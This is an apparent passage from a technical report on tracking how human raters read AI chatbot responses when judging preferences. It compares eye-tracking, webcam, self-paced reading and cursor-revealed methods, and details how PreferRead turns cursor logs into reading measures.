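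The same choice can be made for different reasons, as one of their examples shows. A user asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human expert rejected a response that left out the product's name and exceeded 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini made the same choice, but its explanation mentioned the preferred response's emoji and layout and missed all four of the expert's points. Reasons as specific as the expert's are expensive to collect because they require skilled raters and several rounds of quality control.

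### Do raters know why they chose?

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report what influenced them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and they instead described differences they believed they had seen. Raters in PRISM-X also favoured the rightmost panel, and a menu of reasons would not have revealed that preference.

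In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, and asked for a reason. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu tested whether people comparing AI responses notice when they are asked to justify a choice they didn't make. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After ten of the votes, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. On four of those ten pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected. People reported only 18 of the 200 swaps.

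The two responses in one pair explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the response that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and repeated its claim that Lucifer is "the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun".

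Wu's headline figure, that 91% of swaps went undetected, makes people look more confused than the details suggest. Language models sorted the 200 justifications by content, and a manual check followed:

| What the justification described | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped-in response | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

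The 69 justifications in the second row fitted the participants' real choices. These participants may have written from memory without reading the new page, or sensed that something was wrong and carried on. Only the 42 justifications in the third row clearly defended the wrong response.

The experiment also made the swaps easy to miss. The other response was no longer on the screen, whereas professional tools often keep both visible, as Wu acknowledges. Many of the pairs were probably close, since participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF votes only 56.1% of the time. In ordinary data collection, where nobody swaps the responses, the closest equivalent is a rater who clicks the wrong side by accident and is then asked to explain the choice. A tool can help raters catch this mistake by keeping both responses on the reason page, highlighting the chosen one and letting raters change their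 vote.

There is also evidence that people do not simply invent their reasons. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to find features that distinguish the two responses in a pair, such as the use of emoji or a refusal to answer. They did not give the network the raters' explanations. A language model then compared 5,000 explanations with the features present in each pair, and 60.4% matched at least one of the four main features, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random features that were not present.

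So raters usually mention real differences between the responses, but those differences may not have caused their votes. The participant who defended the wrong Lucifer response also described its text correctly.

### Asking before or after the vote

PreferRead asks for a reason after the vote, while CH-Wang and colleagues asked for marks and reasons first. Asking first could make raters more careful, because they have to find something to cite. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* says that requiring reasons makes raters more careful and reliable. However, every rater in HelpSteer3, one of the datasets it cites, had to give reasons, so that dataset offers no comparison with raters who didn't.

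Asking for reasons first could also distort the vote. A factual error is easier to describe than a pleasant tone, so raters who must give a reason before voting may choose the response whose merits are easier to describe, even if they would rather have received the other one. That would be a serious problem because so much of preference training concerns style.

Wu recommends having raters state their criteria before choosing, but did not test this. CH-Wang and colleagues timed comparisons with and without marking, but did not report whether marking changed the votes. A project could check whether explaining first changes its raters' votes by running a pilot in which two groups judge the same items and only one group explains before choosing.

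Until someone runs that test, a study of reading should collect each vote before asking for reasons. Raters who must explain themselves go back to the text for evidence, and if they do this before voting, the log mixes that reading with the reading they did to decide. Even when the vote comes first, raters may read later items differently because they know they will have to explain their votes.

### When the reason and the reading record conflict

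A hypothetical new rater working on PreferRead's beef patty item chooses the teriyaki response and clicks "More Accurate". The only glaring factual problem in the pair is the other response's claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, but according to the processed log, the rater never read that claim. The cursor went no further than the mention of mustard and other condiments.

The log could be wrong. de Langis and colleagues count a word as read only if the cursor rests on it for at least 160 milliseconds. If a rater crossed "it's used as a weapon" at 150 milliseconds per word, the processed data would show all five words as unread. The raw log would still contain those brief passes, so a researcher should check it first. The rater may also have read a word or two beyond the cursor, because the interface reveals a small area around it.

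If the raw log shows that the cursor never came near the claim, the claim almost certainly played no part in the vote. Developers should not treat this vote as a rater catching a falsehood, or use it to train a separate accuracy score. By "more accurate", the rater may have meant "closer to what the person asked for", which is a fair description of a marinade suggestion. Or the rater may have vaguely disliked the other response and picked the reason that came closest.

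The conflict does not make the vote wrong, because the teriyaki response answers the question and someone could sensibly prefer it after reading one line about condiments. A single item also does not show that the rater was careless or dishonest. There would be more cause for concern if the same rater's reasons repeatedly depended on passages they had never uncovered.

A long pause on the claim would not have confirmed the stated reason either, because the real rater in PreferRead paused there for a long time and still chose the response containing it.

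Free text would make the conflict easier to resolve. If the rater had written "mayonnaise isn't a weapon", that would show they had read the line and the log had missed it. "More Accurate" is too general to expose such an error. A project that relies on a menu should still collect written reasons on a small sample of items, to check how well it records what raters read.

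## Choosing a way to record reading

A reading log can help explain a puzzling vote only if it shows with reasonable accuracy which lines the rater reached. Five methods can produce such a log. A laboratory eye tracker films the eyes under infrared light, and a webcam films them in whatever light the rater has at home. Cursor-revealed text hides everything except a small area around the cursor. Mouse and scroll logging leaves the page unchanged and records the rater's cursor movements and scrolling. In self-paced reading, the rater presses a key to see each new piece of text.

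| Method | What it can locate | Cost | Practical scale | Disturbance to reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory eye tracker | Usually the right word | Expensive device, staff for every session | Dozens of people | Text looks normal, but the head may need a rest and the tracker needs recalibrating |
| Webcam gaze | A large area, such as the left or right response | Low | Hundreds, after many fail calibration | Long calibration, and very large type for anything finer |
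| Cursor-revealed text | A word or two | Low | Hundreds or thousands | Slower reading and less going back |
| Mouse and scroll log | The part of a response on the screen | Almost nothing | Every user of a product | None |
| Self-paced reading | The exact piece on display | Low | Hundreds or thousands | A key press for each piece, with no skipping |

### Eye trackers in the laboratory

Researchers express an eye tracker's error in degrees of visual angle, which measure how much of the field of view something takes up. In *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues calculate that a letter in 20-point type takes up about 0.34° from 60 cm away. A good laboratory tracker is off by about half a degree, or 1.4 letters, so the recorded position usually falls on the word the person is looking at.

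This accuracy takes time and supervision. In their first experiment, participants rested their chin and forehead on a support, and the experimenter recalibrated the tracker every 15 sentences. Reading 100 short sentences and answering a question about each took about 45 minutes. An average PreferRead item has 356 words, counting the prompt and both responses, so reading it once at a typical 238 words a minute takes about a minute and a half. If a rater could get through 15 items in a 45-minute session, collecting PreferRead's 3,000 votes would take 200 sessions, or 150 hours of supervised laboratory time.

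The analysis also takes time. Most eye-tracking software saves gaze coordinates and a picture or video of the screen without connecting the two, so analysts have to draw boxes around the text by hand, which is tedious when every item has different text. *EyeLiveMetrics* (Hienert and Krämer, 2026) presents a browser plugin that matches gaze to words and paragraphs while the person is reading.

### Why webcams lose the word

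Serrano-Carot and colleagues recorded people's gaze with a webcam and a laboratory tracker at the same time. The two sets of gaze positions had a median correlation of 0.805, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

That figure makes the webcam look more accurate than it is, because a correlation does not give the size of the error. Suppose a reader's gaze spreads evenly along a line of 80 characters, so its positions have a standard deviation of about 23 characters. A correlation of 0.8 leaves √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of that spread unexplained. This is about 14 characters, so the webcam would typically be two or three words off.

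For short sentences on a single line, the horizontal correlation was 0.86, but the vertical one was only 0.23. The eyes barely moved up or down, so most of the vertical movement in the webcam data was error. When sentences ran over three or four lines, the webcam's estimate of vertical gaze position was off by 3.5° on average, which is several lines of text in ordinary type.

These conditions were favourable because the participants used a head rest, went through nine calibration screens and wore no glasses. They also read 60-point type, so a sentence of about 12 words filled the screen. An average PreferRead item would need about 30 such screens, so raters could not see two responses side by side.

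The researchers also checked whether the webcam could detect that people look longer at rare words. They compared pairs such as "chatty" and "social" in otherwise identical sentences. The laboratory tracker showed the effect clearly. The webcam data pointed the same way but were too noisy to rule out no difference. The effect became clear in the webcam data only when the researchers pooled nearly all the words in all 100 sentences. Webcams can therefore produce useful averages over many words, but this averaging can't remove the error when the goal is to find out whether one rater read one claim.

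In the third experiment, people used their own webcams at home. The data were much poorer, though they still showed reliable effects of word frequency. Error also depends on the software. WebGazer, a free program that runs in the browser, has an average error of 4.17°, or more than 12 letters in 20-point type. Serrano-Carot and colleagues calculate that reducing this to 1.4 letters would require type so large that only 18 characters fit on a line.

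de Langis and colleagues rejected webcams for PreferRead because of both their calibration and their low frame rate. The frame rate seems to be the smaller problem. Serrano-Carot and colleagues describe a simulation that thinned laboratory recordings to about 31 positions a second, close to what a webcam provides, and still found the effect of word frequency.

Many people also fail the webcam calibration, so they never start reading. *MouseView.js* (Anwyl-Irvine, Armstrong and Dalmaijer, 2021) cites two online studies in which 61% and 62% of participants failed. At that rate, a project would have to recruit about 780 people to end up with 300. Those 300 would not be a random sample, because glasses, poor lighting and cheap cameras all make failure more likely.

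Webcams do better with large targets. Experiments have often succeeded when they only had to measure which half or quarter of the screen someone was looking at. Two responses shown side by side each fill roughly half the screen, so a webcam might show which response a rater is looking at, and for how long.

### One key press at a time

Self-paced reading needs no camera. In the version that the Institute for Language Sciences Labs at Utrecht University offers, a sentence first appears as a row of underlines. Each key press shows the next word or phrase in its normal position and turns the previous one back into underlines. The computer records the time between when each piece appears and the next key press.

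The method is cheap and runs in a browser, but it prevents much of the behaviour that researchers studying raters would want to observe. Readers cannot skip ahead, and in the usual version they cannot go back. Everyone has to pass through every word to reach the end, so a rater who taps the key without reading gets the same word coverage as a careful one, and only their reading times would differ. Those times are also hard to assign to particular words, because the delay that a difficult word causes often appears a word or two later.

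If each key press showed one word, an average PreferRead item would take 356 presses, and a rater's ten items would take more than 3,500. Revealing a whole paragraph with each press would be more practical. Researchers could then measure how long each paragraph was open, but not which sentence the rater was focusing on.

### From blurred pictures to blurred text

Cursor-revealed text is about as cheap as self-paced reading, but it lets people skip and go back. The idea came from eye-movement research in the 1970s, when McConkie and Rayner used an eye tracker to keep text clear only around the point where the reader was looking. Later researchers made the clear area follow the mouse cursor, so they didn't need an eye tracker. With BubbleView, a tool from 2017, people click on a blurred image to uncover small round patches.

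Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues wrote MouseView.js to make the moving window easy to add to online experiments. It covers a web page with a blurred or darkened layer, opens a clear area around the cursor, and saves the cursor's position up to 60 times a second. Blurring is slow because the program takes a screenshot of the page and redraws it, so it would work poorly on a page whose text keeps changing, such as a chatbot response appearing word by word.

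The researchers tested the tool with pairs of pictures, one neutral and the other either disgusting or pleasant. Fifty students viewed the pairs once with an eye tracker and once with the cursor, and the researchers measured how much longer each student spent on one picture than on the other. The results from the two methods correlated at 0.72 for disgusting pictures and 0.54 for pleasant ones, so students who spent less time on the disgusting pictures with the eye tracker tended to spend less time on them with the cursor too.

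The methods differed in the first 1 to 1.5 seconds. The students looked briefly at the disgusting picture before turning away, but the cursor data did not show this first look. Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues conclude that cursor tracking captures deliberate exploration but not quick, automatic reactions. If a rater forms a first impression of two responses at a glance, a cursor log probably won't show it.

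### Mouse Tracking for Reading

Text is harder to track than pictures because the target is a single word. Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2024) adapted the moving window for reading in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*, and PreferRead follows their procedure.

Oğuz, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using MoTR to Probe Agreement Processing in Russian* how the original design balanced precision against effort. The clear area around the cursor measures 100 pixels, for text in 12-point type. If it covered three or four words, researchers could not tell which one the reader was looking at, but a much smaller area would require many quick, tiring movements. The area is off-centre because readers see more on one side of the point they are looking at (the right, in English). Its edge fades gradually, much as vision does.

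The browser saves the cursor's position 20 times a second. Software then finds the word nearest each position and merges consecutive positions on the same word. If "mayonnaise" is the nearest word for eight positions in a row, the reader spent about 400 milliseconds there. A jump over the next two words counts as skipping them, and a later move back to "mayonnaise" counts as a return.

The sampling rate limits how precise these times can be. At 20 positions a second, one extra or missing position changes a word's time by 50 milliseconds, nearly a third of the 160 milliseconds that PreferRead requires before a word counts as read. The DiLi Lab, which publishes code for running MoTR, used 40 positions a second in two experiments and suggests checking the rate before setting such minimum times.

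To validate MoTR, Wilcox and colleagues had people read the Provo Corpus, a set of English texts for which other researchers had already published eye-tracking data. The MoTR times for individual words correlated well with the eye-tracking times, and more closely than the self-paced reading times the team collected for the same texts did. MoTR times also increased linearly with surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable a word is in its context, as eye-tracking times do.

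Their second test used sentences with an ambiguous structure. In "the brother of the surgeon who moved to Leeds", either the brother or the surgeon could have moved. English speakers tend to choose the nearer noun, the surgeon, and MoTR detected this preference with fairly few participants.

People moved the cursor in two ways. Sometimes they stopped on a word and then jumped to another, as the eyes do. At other times they swept the cursor along the line and slowed down at difficult words. A rater who sweeps may never stop completely, so an analysis that looked only for pauses would miss much of that person's reading.

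The eye-tracking data for the Provo Corpus came from different people, so the validation shows only that the average reader keeps the cursor longer on words that the average reader looks at longer. It does not show how well one person's cursor follows that person's eyes on a given line. This matters for PreferRead because it has three raters for each item, too few to average out personal habits.

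It is not yet known whether individual differences in MoTR are stable. *A Multilingual Cross-Method Dataset for Evaluating the Measurement Reliability of Individual Differences* describes a plan by Ding, Gao and Jäger to test this in English, German and Chinese. Each participant will use three methods: MoTR, the maze task, in which readers build a sentence by repeatedly choosing between two words, and a two-way version of self-paced reading. They will use each method in two sessions, so the team can check whether a person who is especially sensitive to rare words in one session is also sensitive to them in the other.

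### Replications in other languages

Oğuz and colleagues made the closest comparison with eye tracking since the original study. They recruited 64 native Russian speakers online to read sentences, some with grammatical errors such as a masculine adjective with a feminine noun. An earlier laboratory study had used similar sentences with an eye tracker.

| Effect of an error on the reading of the noun | Eye tracking | MoTR |
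|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the first visit | 13 ms | 32 ms |
| Extra time in total | 66 ms | 80 ms |
| Increase in the chance of going back to earlier text | 10 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Both methods detected the errors. MoTR's larger time effects do not necessarily mean it is more sensitive, because the margins of error overlap and a slower way of reading may stretch every delay. The difference in how often people go back to earlier text matters more for a study of raters. Oğuz and colleagues suggest that people go back less with MoTR because moving a hand takes more effort than moving the eyes. A cursor log may therefore underestimate how often raters would check earlier text if all of it were visible.

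Popescu and Nisioi (2025), in *Exploring Mouse Tracking for Reading on Romanian Data*, tested the method with five native speakers, who each spent about two hours reading under supervision. They used wider line spacing than the original study so that readers would be less likely to slip onto a neighbouring line. The participants answered between 81% and 92% of the comprehension questions correctly. They tended to spend longer on long words (a correlation of 0.58 between time and word length) and on rare words (−0.53 between time and word frequency).

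Part of the link with length could be mechanical. A cursor moving at a constant speed takes longer to cross a long word even if nobody is reading, and rare words also tend to be long. The surprisal result is better evidence of reading, because each additional bit added about 16 milliseconds after accounting for length and frequency, and constant cursor speed would not produce that pattern. The study supports using MoTR in Romanian, but it had no eye-tracking comparison, so it doesn't show how closely the cursor matched the eyes.

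Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing*, used MoTR with 54 English and 57 Chinese readers and hid the top or bottom half of every word in some texts. The top half carries more information about the word's identity, especially in English, and the reading times reflected this difference. Paying all 111 participants cost about £416 before any platform fees, with each receiving £3.75 for a median of 25 minutes.

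Many raters working at home will use a trackpad instead of a mouse. Carlin-Coleman (2025) allowed both in *Blind Mice*, a master's thesis that replicated an eye-tracking study of long, complex English sentences. Trackpad users took longer but otherwise read in much the same way. A project should therefore record which device each rater uses and avoid comparing raw times between devices.

### Does hiding the text change the vote?

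Decision researchers studied a similar question using Mouselab, a program from the 1980s that shows a choice as a table, with the options along one side and their features along the other. Someone choosing a flat might see closed boxes for each flat's rent, size and location, and has to open a box to read it. The order in which people open the boxes shows whether they study one flat at a time or compare all the rents first.

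Critics object that the boxes may change the process they are supposed to reveal. People who see a whole table may form a quick overall impression, but opening boxes one by one encourages deliberate comparison of facts. The effort of opening each box may also lead people to settle for less information.

The objection applies less strongly to prose, because people can read only a few words at a time even when the whole page is clear. Blurring still makes it harder to scan a response for a key word or glance back at a sentence, and it slows reading. At 238 words a minute, a reader spends about 250 milliseconds on each word, while Popescu and Nisioi's participants, who read blurred text, averaged between 436 and 604 milliseconds. This is only a rough comparison because the languages and texts differ, but at those speeds a 20-word sentence would take about 5 seconds in clear text and 9 to 12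 seconds in blurred text. Raters may therefore skip sentences they would otherwise have checked, such as the last sentence of a weak response.

Slower reading could also make raters more careful. Oğuz and colleagues suggest that moving the cursor may draw attention to parts of a text that people would otherwise miss. Blurring could therefore help raters catch errors in the sentences they uncover but make them less likely to uncover the rest.

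The picture experiments provide some evidence that people avoid unpleasant material more when looking takes effort. In the first MouseView.js experiment, online participants avoided disgusting pictures more strongly on repeated viewings than an earlier eye-tracking group had. But the groups differed in age and setting, and when the same students used both methods, the results were mostly similar.

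One of PreferRead's main findings is that raters often skip the endings of rejected responses, but the interface may cause some of that skipping. Raters who have nearly decided against a response have little reason to keep uncovering it, whereas they might still have glanced at the last few lines in clear text.

A project can measure the effect by showing some raters the same items in clear text. With 1,000 votes in each group, a difference of about 4.4 percentage points in how often raters choose the longer response would be unlikely to arise by chance if all votes were independent. The threshold is somewhat higher because each person casts several votes. The project can also put serious errors in the last lines of responses, as in the pilot test for scrolling boxes, and check whether one group misses more of them. If the two groups vote alike, the reading records are more likely to reflect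 how raters ordinarily read.

### When an ordinary cursor follows the eyes

Plain mouse logging avoids this problem because all the text stays visible, but the cursor may not be where the person is reading. *An Exploration of Cursor tracking Data* (2015) describes three habits that Rodden and colleagues identified on pages of search results. Some people move the cursor along each line as they read, some move it down the page in step with their eyes, and some use it to mark a result.

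Each habit should leave a different trace. Following a line with the cursor produces a slow horizontal movement, then a quick flick back to the left. Following the page produces a slow downward drift. Marking may leave the cursor still for a long time in an empty part of the page. A motionless cursor is therefore ambiguous because the rater could be reading closely, looking elsewhere or taking a break.

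These habits may not carry over to chatbot responses. Search results are links, so people have a reason to keep the cursor near the one they might click. A chatbot response is mostly prose and often has nothing to click. Length probably matters too, because someone can read a short response that fits on the screen without touching the mouse. They have to scroll through a long one, which shows roughly how far they have got. But scrolling also moves new text under a motionless cursor, and a careless researcher would count that text as something the person had pointed to. Researchers who use the cursor as a substitute for gaze should check how closely the two match, separately for short and long responses.

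Scroll logs are better at showing what someone did not read than what they did. If the last paragraph never appeared on the screen, the person cannot have read it. If it was on the screen for 20 seconds, they may have read it, or they may have been looking at the paragraph above. Cursor-revealed text allows the same inference for pieces of text as small as a word or two.

### Which method to use

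For a study with 30 people, a laboratory eye tracker is the best choice if one is available. If each person rated 15 items, the study would collect 450 votes, enough for three votes on each of 150 items. The raters would see ordinary text, and the recordings would include first glances and quick looks back that cursor tracking misses. The tool should also log the mouse and scrolling, which adds almost no expense and shows how well those cheaper records match gaze. Without an eye tracker, the researchers could run MoTR in person, as Popescu and Nisioi did, and watch for people who struggle with the cursor. Thirty people are too few to study subtle differences in reading times this way. In simulations by Oğuz and colleagues, MoTR needed about 200 readers and 72 sentences for an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between two kinds of grammatical error.

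Cursor-revealed text is the most practical method for 1,000 items rated by a crowd. de Langis and colleagues paid each of their 300 raters $3 for a tutorial and ten items, so 3,000 votes with reading records cost $900 before any platform fees. A new project should start with a clear area of about 100 pixels and generous line spacing, and include a practice item. It should also set aside part of its budget for a group that reads clear text. If researchers only need to know which response a rater spent more time on, a timer and a layout that shows one response at a time are enough.

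A deployed chat product should rely on ordinary logs, because few users would accept blurred text or a camera tracking their eyes. On a computer, it can record scrolling, cursor movement and how long each part of a response stays on the screen. On a phone, it can record touches instead of cursor movement. The developers need users' consent to this logging. Before treating any of these measures as signs of reading, they should check them against gaze in a small eye-tracking study on the product's own interface, with responses of typical length. Until then, they can most safely use the logs to identify text that never appeared on the screen.

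## Turning the cursor log into measures of reading

A cursor log records only times and positions, so researchers have to decide which movements count as reading before they can tell whether a rater finished a response. PreferRead is a good example because de Langis and colleagues describe most of these decisions, including a few that are ambiguous.

### How PreferRead produced its log

The team built a web page with jsPsych, free software for running behavioural experiments in a browser. The page shows a blurred prompt with two blurred responses below it, and records when the cursor enters and leaves each character. MoTR's own software saves the cursor's position at fixed intervals instead.

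The team drew 1,000 items at random from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, because people in a pilot found its instructions more intuitive. They left out the longest tenth of items and any pair in which both responses had fewer than three words (e.g. "Sounds good"). The items range from 52 to 825 words, counting the prompt and both responses, so raw reading times are hard to compare between items.

Each of 300 people recruited through Prolific rated ten items, which gave every item three raters. To keep the effort similar, the software picked each person's ten items so that they averaged between 300 and 350 words. But the reported average for the whole dataset is 356 words, which is impossible if every rater's items averaged within that range. Either the range or one of the word counts was looser than described.

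The items appeared in random order, with the responses on random sides. Raters first practised moving the cursor over blurred text. The instructions told them to read as normally as possible and to re-read anything they liked.

### From characters to word times

The processing of word times largely follows *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*. A "stop" here means one unbroken stay of the cursor on one word.

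1. Add up the times for neighbouring characters in the same word. If the cursor spends 30 ms on each of the seven letters of "mustard", the rater made a stop of 210 ms.
2. Discard stops shorter than 160 ms or longer than 4,000 ms.
3. Add up the remaining stops on each word to get its dwell time.
4. Convert each dwell time to a z-score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations.
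5. Sort the z-scores into bins. Bin 0 is for words with no remaining time, bin 1 for z-scores below −1, bin 2 for −1 up to −0.5, bin 3 for −0.5 up to 0.5, bin 4 for 0.5 up to 1, and bin 5 for 1 and above.

Suppose a rater makes one stop on each of eight words:

| Word | Stop (ms) | Kept? | z-score | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | No | – | 0 |
| 2 | 210 | Yes | −0.60 | 2 |
| 3 | 95 | No | – | 0 |
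| 4 | 480 | Yes | 1.85 | 5 |
| 5 | 300 | Yes | 0.22 | 3 |
| 6 | 4,300 | No | – | 0 |
| 7 | 170 | Yes | −0.96 | 2 |
| 8 | 220 | Yes | −0.51 | 2 |

Five of the eight words remain, so word coverage is 62.5%. They average 276 ms, with a standard deviation of 110 ms. This is the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared differences by the number of words. The sample version divides by one less, which raises the standard deviation to 123 ms and moves word 8 into bin 3. With hundreds of words, the two versions are nearly identical.

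The order of steps 2 and 3 affects the result. If a rater stops on a word twice for 100 ms each time, both stops fall below the limit and the word counts as unread, although a single stop of 200 ms would count as reading it.

### What the bins can and can't compare

The bins come from *At a Glance* (Klerke and Plank, 2019), which used eye movements to help train models that label the grammar of sentences. It compared each word with that reader's own average, because some people read more slowly than others. De Langis and colleagues instead standardise the times separately for each rater and item. If a rater spends twice as long on every word of an item, the z-scores stay the same, provided the same stops fall within the limits. The bins therefore show which words stood out within an item, but not whether the rater read that item more carefully than the last one.

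PreferRead also averages the three raters' bins for each word, counting unread words as 0. If two raters skip a word and the third lingers on it, giving bins of 0, 0 and 5, the average is 1.67. A word that all three read briefly, with bins of 2, 2 and 1, has the same average. The difference matters for a study of disagreement, because in the first case one rater may have noticed something that the others missed.

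Klerke and Plank average a word's reading time over only the people who read it, so a word that one person lingered on and everyone else skipped would land in the top bin. They note the drawback that this average doesn't reflect the people who skipped the word. Saving the number of raters who read the word and how long they spent on it avoids both problems.

### What the time limits do

The lower limit removes words that the cursor merely crossed, and the upper limit removes stops during which the rater was probably distracted. Both limits are defaults in the MoTR code. The DiLi Lab lets users change them, and some of its example commands use 200 and 3,000 ms.

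In the worked example, reducing the lower limit from 160 to 80 ms restores word 3 and raises coverage to 75%. It also moves words 2 and 8 from bin 2 to bin 3, although their times are unchanged, because the extra short stop lowers the average. Raising the upper limit to 5,000 ms distorts the results more, because including the 4,300 ms stop raises the average to 947 ms, and word 4, previously in the top bin, then counts as typical.

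Coverage also depends on speed when a rater sweeps the cursor along the line instead of stopping on individual words. At 50 ms per letter, a steady sweep gives a three-letter word 150 ms and a four-letter word 200 ms, so the limit removes words like "the", roughly as intended. At 30 ms per letter, it removes every word of up to five letters. Words in the English news articles that Ding and colleagues used average 4.6 letters, so a rater sweeping at that speed would seem to have skipped most of the text. A researcher can separate speed from skipping by also computing the share of words that the cursor touched for any length of time.

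Logs that save positions at fixed intervals can only measure time in multiples of that interval, so the same limit is stricter when sampling is slower. For example, the shortest measurable time above 160 ms is 200 ms at 20 positions a second and 175 ms at 40.

The upper limit discards long stops instead of shortening them. If a rater spends 4.3 seconds on "weapon" in the beef patty item, the processed record marks that word as unread, and anyone using the record to decide whether the rater saw the claim would get the wrong answer. It would be safer to count the word as read and leave its duration out of the averages.

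The paper defines coverage inconsistently. In the processing section, coverage includes only words whose stops fall within both limits, which gives 62.5% in the example. In the table of measures, it is the percentage of words hovered over for at least 160 ms, with no upper limit, which gives 75%.

Eye-movement researchers use shorter limits. *Combining automation and expertise* (2025), which presents a tool for cleaning gaze data, gives 80 and 800 ms as common values. Those limits would not suit a cursor log because cursor stops tend to be longer. Their origins are also unclear. Godwin, Lee and Drieghe (2025), in *A multiverse analysis of cleaning and analyzing procedures of eye movement data*, asked the manufacturer of a widely used eye tracker where its default cleaning procedure came from. The manufacturer said it came from an in-house program at one university laboratory, and Godwin and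 colleagues know of no published test of it.

They then took recordings of 100 people reading 78 sentences and analysed them in 1,890 defensible ways. Readers spent longer on rare words than on common ones in every analysis that ran successfully, but the difference ranged from 10.5 to 16.6 ms. The choice of statistical model affected the results more clearly than the settings for merging and removing short and long fixations, which had little effect.

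This is reassuring for averages over thousands of stops, but less so for coverage, which counts how many words fall on each side of a limit. A rater who typically spends about 160 ms on a word could have high or low coverage depending on a difference of a few milliseconds. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* (2021) describes a study that discarded all fixations under 300 ms, which removed at least half the data because the median was in that range. Researchers should report what share of stops each limit removes and recompute coverage with lower limits of 100 and 200 ms, because a conclusion that holds at only one setting probably reflects the choice of setting.

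### From section visits to a reading path

The reading path is the order in which the cursor moves between the prompt, response A and response B, without regard to individual words. De Langis and colleagues count a visit to a section only if it lasts at least one second. In one of their examples, two of three raters briefly moved the cursor across a response before reading the prompt, most likely because they did not yet have it under control.

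Suppose the log shows the prompt for 20 seconds, B for 0.4, A for 35, B for 30 and A for 6. The 0.4-second visit drops out, leaving prompt–A–B–A. The path has three moves, so its length is 3. The rater left A and came back, so A was re-read. The move from A to B and back is a loop. Changing the shortest visit that counts changes all of this:

| Shortest visit counted | Path | Length | Re-read | Loops |
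|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | prompt–B–A–B–A | 4 | A and B | 2 |
| 1 second | prompt–A–B–A | 3 | A | 1 |
| 10 seconds | prompt–A–B | 2 | Neither | 0 |

One second is long enough to read two or three words through the blur. The one-second minimum removes most accidental crossings, but it also removes real checks, such as a glance back at a date. A longer minimum would remove more of these checks, while a shorter one would let more accidental crossings count as signs of indecision.

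After dropping a short visit, the program should merge the visits before and after it if both were to the same section. For example, if the cursor was on section A for 10 seconds, B for 0.4 seconds and A again for 12 seconds, dropping B leaves two visits to A in a row. Unless these are merged, the program might count a move or a re-reading that never happened.

The vote buttons need their own label in the log. If the button for A sits inside A's box and the rater hesitates over it, the hesitation will be logged as a final visit to A, even though the rater was no longer reading. This error would always favour the chosen response, so averaging over many raters would not remove it.

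Reading paths also depend on the layout. In OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues showed the two responses on separate screens, one after the other, and then asked raters to choose. Raters couldn't move back and forth between the texts, so loops and re-reading of a whole response can't be compared between that dataset and PreferRead.

### Defining the measures

PreferRead has one yes-or-no measure of re-reading for each section and another for loops. The remaining measures are numbers.

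| Measure | How to calculate it | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | Did the rater return to a section after a counted visit to another one? | Yes for A, no for B and the prompt |
| Loop | Did the rater go from one response to the other and back? | Yes, once |
| Path length | Count the moves between sections before the vote | 3 |
| Time per word | Divide the time spent on both responses by their number of words | 173, 276 or 727 ms |
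| Word coverage | Divide the number of words read by the number of words shown | 62.5% |

After the vote, the researcher relabels responses A and B as chosen or rejected. If the rater in the example voted for A, the record shows that they re-read the chosen response.

The paper defines a loop in two ways. In the table of measures, going back and forth once (A–B–A) is enough, but the analysis of agreement describes people who did so at least twice. "At least twice" is also unclear, because A–B–A–B contains two overlapping loops (A–B–A and B–A–B), while two complete round trips need A–B–A–B–A. It is better to save the number of times a rater returned to a response directly from the other, which is one for A–B–A and two for A–B–A–B. Anyone using the data can then apply whichever definition they need.

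Time per word can be calculated in three ways. If the eight words in the earlier example made up both responses, the surviving stops would add up to 1,380 ms, which is 173 ms per word over all eight words or 276 ms over the five words read. Dividing the whole 5,815 ms, including the discarded stops, by all eight words gives 727 ms. The first figure falls when a rater skips text, the second measures pace on the words the rater read, and the third includes pauses to think. All three are useful, but only if the researcher states which one is in the table.

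Coverage also depends on what counts as a word. The responses in PreferRead begin with the label "Assistant:", which raters mostly skip. In a 15-word response, skipping the label lowers coverage by nearly seven percentage points. 100% coverage is therefore not a sensible target, and de Langis and colleagues excluded only trials with coverage below 10%.

They also measured how much two raters focused on the same words. They divided the number of words both focused on by the number at least one focused on. If one rater focused on words 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 and another on words 1, 2, 4 and 6, they share two of seven words, an overlap of 0.29.

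The paper defines a focused word as one with at least a "short" duration, meaning bin 2 or higher, but the reported average overlaps of 0.13 to 0.16 are too low for that definition. The 160 ms limit has already removed the shortest times, so few words fall into bin 1 and nearly every word read should count as focused. Two raters who each read a random 57% of the words, about the average coverage, would have an overlap of about 0.40. Real raters should overlap more, since both will tend to stop on long words. The analysis therefore probably used a stricter definition than the one in the text.

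### Separating reading from re-reading

PreferRead's dwell time is the total duration of all surviving stops on a word, whether the rater was reading it for the first time or checking it before voting. Other reading studies measure first readings and later checks separately, and their measures can also be computed from PreferRead's cursor log.

Suppose a rater spends 300 ms on "mayonnaise", goes back to "condiments" for 200 ms, returns to "mayonnaise" for 250 ms and then reads on.

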